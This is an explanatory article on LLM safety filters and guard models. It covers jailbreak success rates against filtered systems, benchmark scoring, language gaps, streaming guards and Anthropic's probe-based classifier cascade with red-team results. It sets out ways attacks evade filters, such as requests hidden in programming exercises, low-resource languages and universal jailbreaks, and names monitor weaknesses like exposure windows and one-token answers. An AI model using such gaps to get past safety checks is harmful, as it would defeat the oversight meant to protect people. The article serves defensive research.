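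In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), Xin, Chen and colleagues at CISPA, a German centre for information security, examined the same question with filters that were already in use. They point out that most jailbreak studies attack a model without filters, whereas a real attacker has to get past the filters too. They count an attack on the whole system as successful only if the prompt passes the prompt filter, the answer passes the answer filter and the answer is actually harmful.

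One study tested ten attack methods on seven models behind six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. TAP, an automated attack that uses one model to rewrite prompts for another, succeeded 98% of the time against the small open model Mistral-7B. When Llama Guard checked both prompts and answers, only 8% of the attempts passed both checks. Another attack succeeded 99% of the time against the unfiltered model, but Llama Guard blocked every attempt.

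The pass rates include attempts that the main model had already refused, so they are only an upper bound on the success rates against the whole system. If only 8% of TAP's attempts passed the filter, at most 8% can have succeeded.

These results show that testing models without filters can greatly overstate how often attackers succeed. But the results probably also overstate how well the filters work, because most of the attacks were designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to evade a separate filter. Xin and colleagues found that attacks that hid their meaning better also got past some filters more often.

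High detection rates may also come from blocking too much. PromptGuard, a filter for jailbreaks, caught nearly every attack from the prompt alone, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. On ordinary requests without jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, acting as a filter, caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%. The false positives included a request for a poem about the Holocaust. Some providers would rather block others, such as a request to describe how the perpetrators planned a particular school shooting, so the false positive rate depends partly on whose rules decide what is harmless.

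### Why the same filter gets different scores

Developers usually compare filters by their F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores can be misleading. PromptGuard flagged everything in the CISPA study's set of ordinary requests, half of which were harmful, so its precision was 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 67%. InjecGuard, a related filter, wrongly flagged only 6% of harmless prompts, but its F1 score was lower, at 60%, because it missed more than half of the harmful ones.

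A filter's score also depends on the rules behind the test. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt F1 scores for the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which is built to check answers as they appear. Both columns below use the same model and differ only in how they treat "controversial" content.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 75.3 | 80.1 |
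| OpenAI Moderation | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Aegis | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 80.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| Average | 86.7 | 85.5 |

The two settings have almost equal averages, but the strict one is more than ten points better on Aegis and the loose one is more than six points better on OpenAI's test. This is probably because the people who labelled Aegis counted more borderline prompts as harmful. Kavumba and colleagues similarly attribute the loose setting's lead over their own filter on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation to a probable mismatch between policies. A provider learns more from the benchmark whose rules most resemble its own, or from a test it has labelled itself, than from the average.

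The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the largest non-streaming version an average of 90.0 on these seven benchmarks, but that average uses whichever setting scored better on each one. Either setting alone averages about 86. The lower figure is the fairer guide because a provider can't switch settings according to which benchmark a user's prompt resembles.

Labeling errors make the filters even harder to compare. HaloGuard's smaller model averages 90.9 on the same benchmarks, with a false negative rate of 9.5%. Its developers reviewed the failures and concluded that most of the prompts it seemed to miss were mislabeled. That conclusion favors their own model, but if it is even partly right, differences of a point or two between the best filters mean little.

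### Gaps between languages

Attackers once had considerable success translating harmful requests into languages that were rare in a model's training data. The leading models themselves now refuse such requests nearly as reliably as those in widely used languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an earlier test of the method with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results in widely used and less widely used languages differed by no more than 1%.

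The better guard models perform fairly evenly across widely spoken languages, but African languages are much harder. In the comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard in its loose setting ranges from 82.7 in Chinese to 91.1 in Arabic, with English at 89.4. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that nearly half the guard models it tested had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling safe content from unsafe. Models that did well in English often had the largest gaps between languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) also found the highest scores in English, where the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97.26. It warns that such results do not carry over to African languages.

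AISI warned that attackers could exploit these gaps, and they hurt honest users too. In *AfriGuard*, the weaker open models tended to flag more safe content, so a nurse writing in one of these languages could be refused more often than a colleague asking the same thing in English.

Developers can reduce the gap without collecting examples in every language. CREST's developers grouped 100 languages by similarity and trained the filter on 13 widely used ones from those groups, expecting it to apply what it learned to the rest. *PolyGuard* (2025) combines real conversations with human-checked translations, for a total of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. HaloGuard's training data includes harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages.

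### Requests that look harmless until the answer exists

Even a better-trained filter cannot use information that the prompt lacks. Some attackers hide the request, for instance in a programming exercise that the main model must work through before the meaning appears. When Xin and colleagues tried such an attack on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10% of the prompts but 59% of the answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. The main model had decoded requests that the filters missed in the prompts.

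In other cases the prompt hides nothing. A novelist may ask for a scene in which a chemist shows an apprentice around her laboratory. The main model could write about the smell, the heat and the apprentice's nerves, or give the chemist a speech that contains a usable recipe. A filter that sees only the prompt has to allow both scenes or block both. Blocking such requests would turn away many novelists to prevent a few dangerous answers. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues turned to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

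## Checking an answer while it is being written

An exchange classifier has the most evidence once the answer is complete, but by then a streaming chatbot has shown the user everything. The operator can either hold text back until the classifier has checked it, which adds delay, or show text immediately and cut the answer off if the classifier flags it, which risks exposing the user to harmful text.

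AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode that customers of Amazon's cloud service can choose. The user receives each piece of text immediately while the filter scans it in the background. This adds no delay, but the user may see inappropriate text until the scan finishes. Amazon does not support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because the user may already have read it.

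### Delay against exposure

Suppose a model writes 50 words a second, so a 300-word answer takes six seconds. The filter checks the answer in 25-word chunks. Each chunk takes half a second to write and 0.1 seconds to check.

| What the operator does | First words appear after | Answer is complete after | Harmful words the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the whole answer | 6.1 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
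| Holds each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.6 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
| Holds each chunk and pauses the model for every check | 0.6 s | 7.2 s | 0 |
| Shows every word at once | almost no time | 6 s | 6 to 30 |

The last row depends on where in a chunk the harm starts. If it starts with the first word, the user sees all 25 words of the chunk and the five that the model writes during the check. If it starts with the last word, the user sees that word and the next five.

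If the model writes v words per second and the operator holds each chunk of c words for a check lasting t seconds, the first words appear after c/v + t seconds. If the operator instead shows words as they are written, the user sees at most c + vt harmful words, which is the number the model writes in c/v + t seconds. Smaller chunks reduce both the delay and the exposure. With five-word chunks, the delay falls to 0.2 seconds and the exposure to at most ten words, but the answer needs 60 checks instead of 12, and each has to finish in the 0.1 seconds that the model takes to write the next chunk.

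The zeros in the table are based on the assumption that the filter detects harm as soon as it checks the chunk that contains it. If a dangerous recipe looks like ordinary chemistry until the fourth chunk, the user has already seen the first three, even though the filter checked each of them. The only way to avoid this is to hold the whole answer until the filter has checked all of it.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the delays for a real guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per check. Their average answer had 16 chunks of about ten tokens. Pausing generation for every check added 576 milliseconds. Generating the next chunk during each check added only the 36 milliseconds needed to check the final chunk, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the guard fell slightly behind, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

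Other guards score every token. Kavumba and colleagues divide the guard's time per decision, r, by the main model's time per token, g. If the ratio ρ = r/g is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. If it is above 1, they estimate that ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 extra tokens get through, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up, so a guard that takes 2.5 times as long as the model lets through two. The largest version of their guard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A main model of the same size took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so the guard was barely fast enough, but a larger model took 99.2 milliseconds, which left plenty of time.

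A fast guard can therefore keep this part of the exposure very small, but the user may still see much more if the guard needs several sentences to recognise the harm.

### Why fragments are harder than whole answers

Two sentences into the novelist's laboratory scene, the chemist may have opened a cupboard and started to explain what is inside. The next sentence could describe the apprentice's nerves or begin a usable recipe. A whole answer includes what comes next, so a classifier trained on whole answers has not been trained on text that is harmless so far but could become harmful.

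Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained language models of several sizes to judge complete answers, then measured how much accuracy they lost when judging the same kind of answers after every token. The largest model's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The model still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but it flagged 37% of the harmless ones. A smaller model's F1 fell from 98.19 to 87.79.

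Part of the trouble is probably the number of checks. A filter that checks a 300-word answer after every word has 300 chances to raise a false alarm, compared with one for a filter that reads only the complete answer. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would stop 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, of harmless answers. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring fragments are nearly identical and tend to get similar scores, but a false alarm rate that is acceptable for one check can still be far too high for hundreds.

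A guard can also raise the alarm too late. When Yu and colleagues trained a guard on complete answers only, its first alarm on one set of harmful answers came in about the ninth sentence on average. After they added partial answers to the training data, the average was between the second and third sentences.

Whole-answer guards are also slow here, because they usually reread everything from the beginning at each check. For an answer of n chunks, that means reading 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 chunks, or 78 instead of 12 in the example above. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard processes each new token without rereading the earlier ones, so according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* its processing time grows almost in proportion to the answer's length.

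The simplest way to train a classifier to judge partial answers is to cut answers into pieces and give every piece the label of the complete answer. Kavumba and colleagues point out that this marks words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they open a harmful answer. The same words also open harmless answers, so their labels conflict. With many answers to each prompt, these labels would average out to a sensible estimate of risk, but with only a few, the classifier can fit the labels more easily by ignoring the answer and judging the prompt.

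Better labels do not necessarily prevent this. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) trained a guard on 478,532 answers and labelled the harmful ones unsafe only from the point where the harm began. However, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, because models that comply with a dangerous request tend to start answering it immediately. When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

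A guard like this can block a refusal just because the request was dangerous, and it adds little beyond the prompt filter. Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on 106,043 new answers aimed at its mistakes. About half of these were unsafe, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. They then averaged the guard's weights from before and after this training. The guard's average F1 on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms.

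Another method keeps the whole-answer labels but gives some words more weight in training. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a probe that reads the main model's activations as it writes. In a harmful answer, the words that the probe already scores as risky get the most weight, so the harmful label has little effect on a harmless opening. A harmless answer has no truly risky passage to dominate, so a similar opening gets relatively more weight and pushes the probe towards scoring such openings as safe. Early in training the scores mean little, and the method weights all words almost equally until the scores begin to differ.

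### Labels for individual words

Li and colleagues designed their Streaming Content Monitor from the start to judge unfinished answers. They needed to know which words in a harmful answer were harmful, and first tried two automatic methods, but neither gave reasonable labels. One was to look for words that an uncensored model was much more likely to write than its safety-trained version, and the other was to ask a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

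The researchers settled on a cruder rule. A language model labelled each sentence, and they discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. In each harmful sentence, they marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions. This produced 29,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. The rule makes obvious errors, and would mark "kitchen" as harmful in a sentence about making poison at home. But it avoids marking a whole answer as harmful because of one passage.

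During training, the monitor has one output that scores each token and another that scores the complete answer. An extra term in the training objective penalises the monitor for rating an answer as harmful without rating any of its tokens as harmful. If h is the score for the whole answer and w is the highest token score, the term favours higher values of 1 − h + hw. This is close to 1 when h is low or both scores are high, and close to 0 when h is high and w is low. The researchers remove the whole-answer output after training, so in use the monitor only scores tokens as they arrive. It stops the answer once k tokens have scored above a threshold.

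The monitor was nearly as accurate as classifiers that read the whole answer. The medium-sized version had an average F1 of 97.91, compared with 98.19 for a whole-answer classifier of the same size. The largest version scored 97.45, compared with 92.75 for its whole-answer counterpart, but that counterpart did worse than much smaller ones, so it was a weak baseline. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%.

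Some of this speed may come from the prompt. Nearly all the harmful answers in the dataset came from harmful prompts, and most of the harmless answers came from harmless prompts. A filter that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would be right for almost 79% of the pairs. The monitor does far better, so it must also use the answer. But the 18% figure does not show how quickly it would detect a harmful answer to a harmless prompt.

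The limit k lets an operator choose between speed and caution. When Li and colleagues raised it, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low limit for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. Because the monitor counts alarms across the whole answer, a long harmless answer is more likely to reach the limit than a short one.

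### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, looks for the first point at which the text is already unsafe, an approach called boundary detection. To find that point in each training answer, the Qwen team cut the answer off after every token and had several language models continue it. A position became a candidate if the non-streaming Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial.

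This test alone could place the boundary too early, because some models continue almost any opening in a harmful way. The team therefore asked a large language model to judge only the words written so far. The first position that met both conditions became the boundary. Tokens before it were labeled safe, and the boundary token and everything after it got the same label as the complete answer.

To test the guard, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers. In about 86% of them, the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a loss of about two points on ordinary accuracy tests compared with the version that checks whole answers. The guard had more trouble when the text included the informal reasoning that some models write before an answer, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of those cases.

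A boundary detector is meant to leave the novelist's scene alone until the recipe begins. It can act only after some harmful text has been generated, so if the operator shows words immediately, the user may see the beginning of the recipe.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues introduced in April 2026, estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. An answer that has promised instructions for a bomb but not yet given the first step may still be safe for a boundary detector, while a forecaster should already give it a high score. Its target is

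V*(x, y≤t) = E[O(x, y≤t ∥ ỹ)], with ỹ drawn from q(· | x, y≤t)

Here x is the prompt, y≤t is the first t tokens of the answer, and ỹ is a possible continuation. The distribution q describes which continuations are likely, and ∥ joins the continuation to the existing text. O is a safety judge that scores the completed answer from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the likely continuations. The value of a partial answer is therefore the average harm of the complete answers it could become.

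Nobody can generate every continuation, so the researchers estimate the value from a sample of M:

v̂t = (1/M) × [O(x, y≤t ∥ ỹ1) + … + O(x, y≤t ∥ ỹM)]

Each estimate used M = 16 continuations, four from each of four language models, with the non-streaming Qwen3Guard as the judge. If the judge gave 1 to four continuations of the novelist's scene and 0 to the other twelve, the estimate would be 4/16, or 0.25. StreamGuard learns to predict these estimates, so it does not generate any continuations while the user waits. By default, it treats a score above 0.5 as unsafe.

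Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards on the Qwen team's 813 harmful answers. They counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. The table gives results as percentages and model sizes in billions of parameters. Qwen3Guard-Stream is in its strict setting.

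| Guard | Size | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard | 1 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard | 3 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard | 8 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

At the largest size, StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. The difference in misses is about 24 answers. Their false alarm rates, 4.5% and 4.6%, are effectively equal because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. At the middle size, StreamGuard caught more harmful answers but raised more false alarms.

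The test measures timing poorly, however, because the first sentence is the harmful one in 91% of the 813 answers. A guard that judges only the prompt and fires on the first word would look well timed on those answers. It would also look well timed on the other 9%, because an alarm that comes before any harmful text counts as on time. The false alarm test limits indiscriminate blocking, but it does not show whether a guard can wait through several harmless paragraphs and then fire at the right moment.

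The results also depend on the threshold. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which introduces a detector called ToRA that needs less computation, tested guards on the same 813 answers with thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms. At that setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of the harmful answers and ToRA caught 83.6%. SingProbe did better than both on SingStreamBench, a newer test of whether guards avoid raising false alarms during harmless openings. But the same language model labelled both that test and SingProbe's training data, which may have given SingProbe an advantage.

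Forecasting can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless. How often this happens depends partly on how the developers combine the scores of the sampled continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst score of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. When they used the best score, false alarms fell to 4.1% and on-time alarms fell to 82.5%. The novelist would probably get more scenes past the version trained on the best score than the one trained on the average.

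The choice of models that write the continuations also matters. When one small Qwen model wrote them all, StreamGuard was on time for only 85.9% of the answers. A provider whose own model behaves differently from the ones used in training could therefore get poor forecasts. The training data is easy to reuse, though, because StreamGuard's estimates are tied to pieces of text rather than to positions in one model family's tokens, as boundary labels are. The researchers successfully used these estimates to train guards from two other families.

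### Whole sentences and second alarms

SentGuard checks an answer each time the main model completes a sentence. The model writes into a hidden buffer and continues with the next sentence while the guard checks everything written up to the end of the last one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. If the guard recognises harmful content in the sentence where it starts, the user sees none of it.

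Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut harmful answers short most often around the first unsafe sentence, to focus training on the point where the verdict has to change. Across five tests, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point. On the same tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70% and 9.3%. Yu and colleagues built one of the tests, but SentGuard also leads on the other four, by about 91% to 78%.

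The two-sentence count starts at the beginning of the answer, not where the harm begins. If an answer turns dangerous in its sixth sentence, a guard that flags it in the second gets full credit, whether it predicted the danger or only reacted to the prompt. The false alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on one set of harmless answers to 15.2% on another.

The user sees nothing until the first sentence has been written and checked. The delay is hardly noticeable when that sentence is short, but SentGuard finds sentences by their punctuation, and a long block of code or a table may contain few full stops. An operator would then need another rule for dividing the text, such as a maximum length.

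Token-level guards can reduce false alarms by flagging an answer only if two tokens in a row look unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses this rule, and Kavumba and colleagues used it for StreamGuard. In the earlier example, a filter with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each of 300 words would wrongly stop 26% of harmless answers. If the filter required two alarms in a row, the chance at any given place would be 0.001 × 0.001, and it would wrongly stop only about 0.03%. The real improvement is smaller because a phrase that triggers one false alarm often triggers another on the next word.

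The rule delays every stop by at least one token, and can delay it longer if the scores go up and down. With false alarms limited to 1%, Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay was 17 tokens, compared with about 8 for ToRA, which acts on a single alarm. *Run One, Get Two* cautions that the different rules may explain part of this gap.

Very short answers are a more serious problem. If someone asks whether a plan for an attack would work, "Yes" may be a harmful answer, but a single token can never produce two alarms in a row. Such answers are rare in most tests, so the average scores hardly show the weakness. Lenin and colleagues therefore use a two-part rule. If pt is the guard's estimate after token t that the answer is unsafe, the guard fires when

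pt ≥ 0.975, or both pt−1 and pt ≥ 0.70

One very confident score, above 0.975, is enough to stop a short answer, while less certain scores need a second one to confirm them. This weakens the protection against false alarms, because one mistaken score can again stop a harmless answer.

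## Screening all traffic cheaply and escalating suspicious cases

A filter that checks answers as the model writes them has to run on all of a provider's traffic, although very little of it is harmful. A larger, more accurate filter therefore adds computation to every harmless conversation. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers increased the computation needed by almost a quarter. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, designed to be harder to evade while adding only a small fraction of that extra computation. They built it in stages and paid people to attack each version. Like the first classifiers, it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

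### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The first system checked the prompt and the answer with separate filters, so an attacker could disguise a harmful exchange so that neither looked dangerous on its own. Such disguises usually make the main model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy even less.

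An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first checks the prompt alone, as a prompt filter would. Then, as the main model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation that led to it. The software stores the results of earlier processing, so the classifier doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

Cunningham and colleagues had their prompt filter, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the answer as well as the prompt. This required no special training, but it used about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters because the old answer filter was a smaller model.

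To compare the two designs, the researchers gave paid participants eight forbidden questions and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, one that would work on all eight. A language model graded each answer against a list of details an unguarded model would provide. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the unguarded model's score.

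Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair of filters in about 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

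To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and a larger one checks only what the first flags. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges much more often without annoying users, because its flags trigger a second check instead of a refusal. The larger classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was an internal model about a third of its size.

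Suppose that running the costly classifier on one exchange costs 1. If the cheap classifier costs r and passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

r + e

With r = 0.33 and e = 0.10, the total is 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that total because it reads all the traffic. Halving the share of exchanges passed on, from 10% to 5%, would therefore lower the total only to 0.38, while halving the first classifier's compute would lower it to about 0.27.

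The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the new costly classifier and its more efficient software, which would have cut the cost to a third even if the classifier had been run on all traffic. The cascade reduced the cost by a further factor of about 1.8.

A cascade can also miss attacks that its second, more compute-intensive classifier would have caught. If the first classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those it receives, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Improving the second classifier can't recover the 2% that never reach it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their earlier red-teaming. Requiring both classifiers to flag an exchange also reduces wrongful refusals. If the first escalates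 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 0.5% of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges are refused.

Participants made about 569,000 attempts against the cascade and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Finding one took 33 hours on average. None of the five yielded detailed answers to all eight questions.

### A probe inside the main model

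Since the cheap classifier made up most of the bill, the next step was to replace it with a probe. A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, but the main model has already done so. At every layer it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. A probe reuses these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

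p<sub>t</sub> = σ(Wᵀψ<sub>t</sub> + b)

Here ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The total inside the brackets is called a logit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a positive logit means a higher one.

Running the probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

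The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels came from a large classifier built on the same model, and about a quarter of the available training data was enough. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as many as its high-compute one. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe when it used activations from every layer, and more did when it used fewer layers.

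The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions. A toxicologist would notice these false positives if the probe could refuse requests by itself, but as the first step of a cascade it only sends the question for another check. The 1.4% may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point in the answer, even if a user of a streaming service would already have seen something harmful.

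### Training the probe on unfinished answers

The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes the problem with harmless openings described in the section on streaming. If one version of the novelist's laboratory scene goes on to give a usable recipe and another goes on to describe the apprentice's nerves, their shared opening is labeled harmful in the first and harmless in the second.

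Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to average the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

Averaging the logits over a window of tokens prevents one alarming word from setting off the probe. If a single token has a logit of 10 and the fifteen before it have −2, the average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, which still indicates harmless text. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the researchers replaced this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight. The running average is easier to operate because the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

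The second change was to give some positions in the answer more weight than others. The quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss, is

L = Σ w<sub>t</sub> × ℓ(y, σ(z̄<sub>t</sub>)), with w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(z̄<sub>s</sub>/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for a predicted probability p, which is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The weights w<sub>t</sub> add up to 1, with most of the weight on positions with high logits. A τ close to 0 puts nearly all the weight on the position with the highest logit, and a very large τ weights all positions almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

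Suppose that, partway through training, the probe gives the novelist's opening an average logit of −4 and the recipe a logit of 4. If we count one position of each, the recipe gets 99.97% of the weight and the opening gets 0.03%. The "harmful" label therefore has almost no effect on the opening's score, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless.

In the harmless scene, the same formula gives the most weight to mistakes. If fifteen positions have a logit of −4 and a passage about the apprentice's nerves wrongly gets 2, that passage receives 96% of the weight, and training pushes its score down hard. SingProbe's training uses the same principle.

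The weights depend on how harmful the probe rates each position, not on how confident it is. If confident "harmless" scores also received large weights, training on the harmful label would again penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. In tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

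In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe still counts in the final decision, which combines the logits of both:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × z<sub>classifier</sub>

Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a final score above 0, and the probe gives the toxicologist's question a logit of 2. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the answer. If the classifier gives it −4, a much stronger indication that the question is harmless, the score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the system allows the answer.

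Combining a probe with a text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the red-team exchanges by how harmful each classifier rated them, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain, although it took far more compute than adding a probe. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the results. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so tuning the weights probably made little difference for that pair.

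Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that activations are also harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. That is plausible, since the main model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer. However, the difference in rankings shows only that the probe picks up something the text classifiers miss, not how well it would resist an attacker who could observe its scores and search for prompts that lower them.

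The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers tested it on live traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% based on the combined score. About one escalated exchange in 110 would therefore have ended in a refusal.

The probe uses almost no compute, so r in the formula is close to 0 and the total is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This roughly eightfold reduction matches what the researchers report.

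Only a provider with access to the main model's activations can use this method. A company that builds an app on another provider's model receives only text, so it would have to pay for a separate classifier to screen everything.

### How the four systems compare

The table combines the results for the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The cost column gives the computing needed for moderation as a percentage of what the old pair of filters needed. The last column shows the share of real traffic that each system refused, or would have refused.

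| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

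The reduction in computing is large and well supported. According to Anthropic, the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

The final system's refusal rate is less impressive. It refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, about 500 exchanges per million compared with 380 and 360. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science might explain part of the increase, but the systems guarded different models at different times, so the traffic may also have changed. The figures include refusals of harmful requests, so they do not show how many honest users each system turned away.

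The final refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the later version of the original two-filter design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Anthropic correctly reports an 87% drop, but compares the final rate with the original classifiers, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Most of the improvement since the original system therefore came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was introduced.

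### What the red-team counts can establish

The last step in the table appears to cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but the lower figure rests on a single discovery. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 198 × 0.0088, or about 1.74, discoveries on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, gives the chance of seeing at most one:

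e^−1.74 × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

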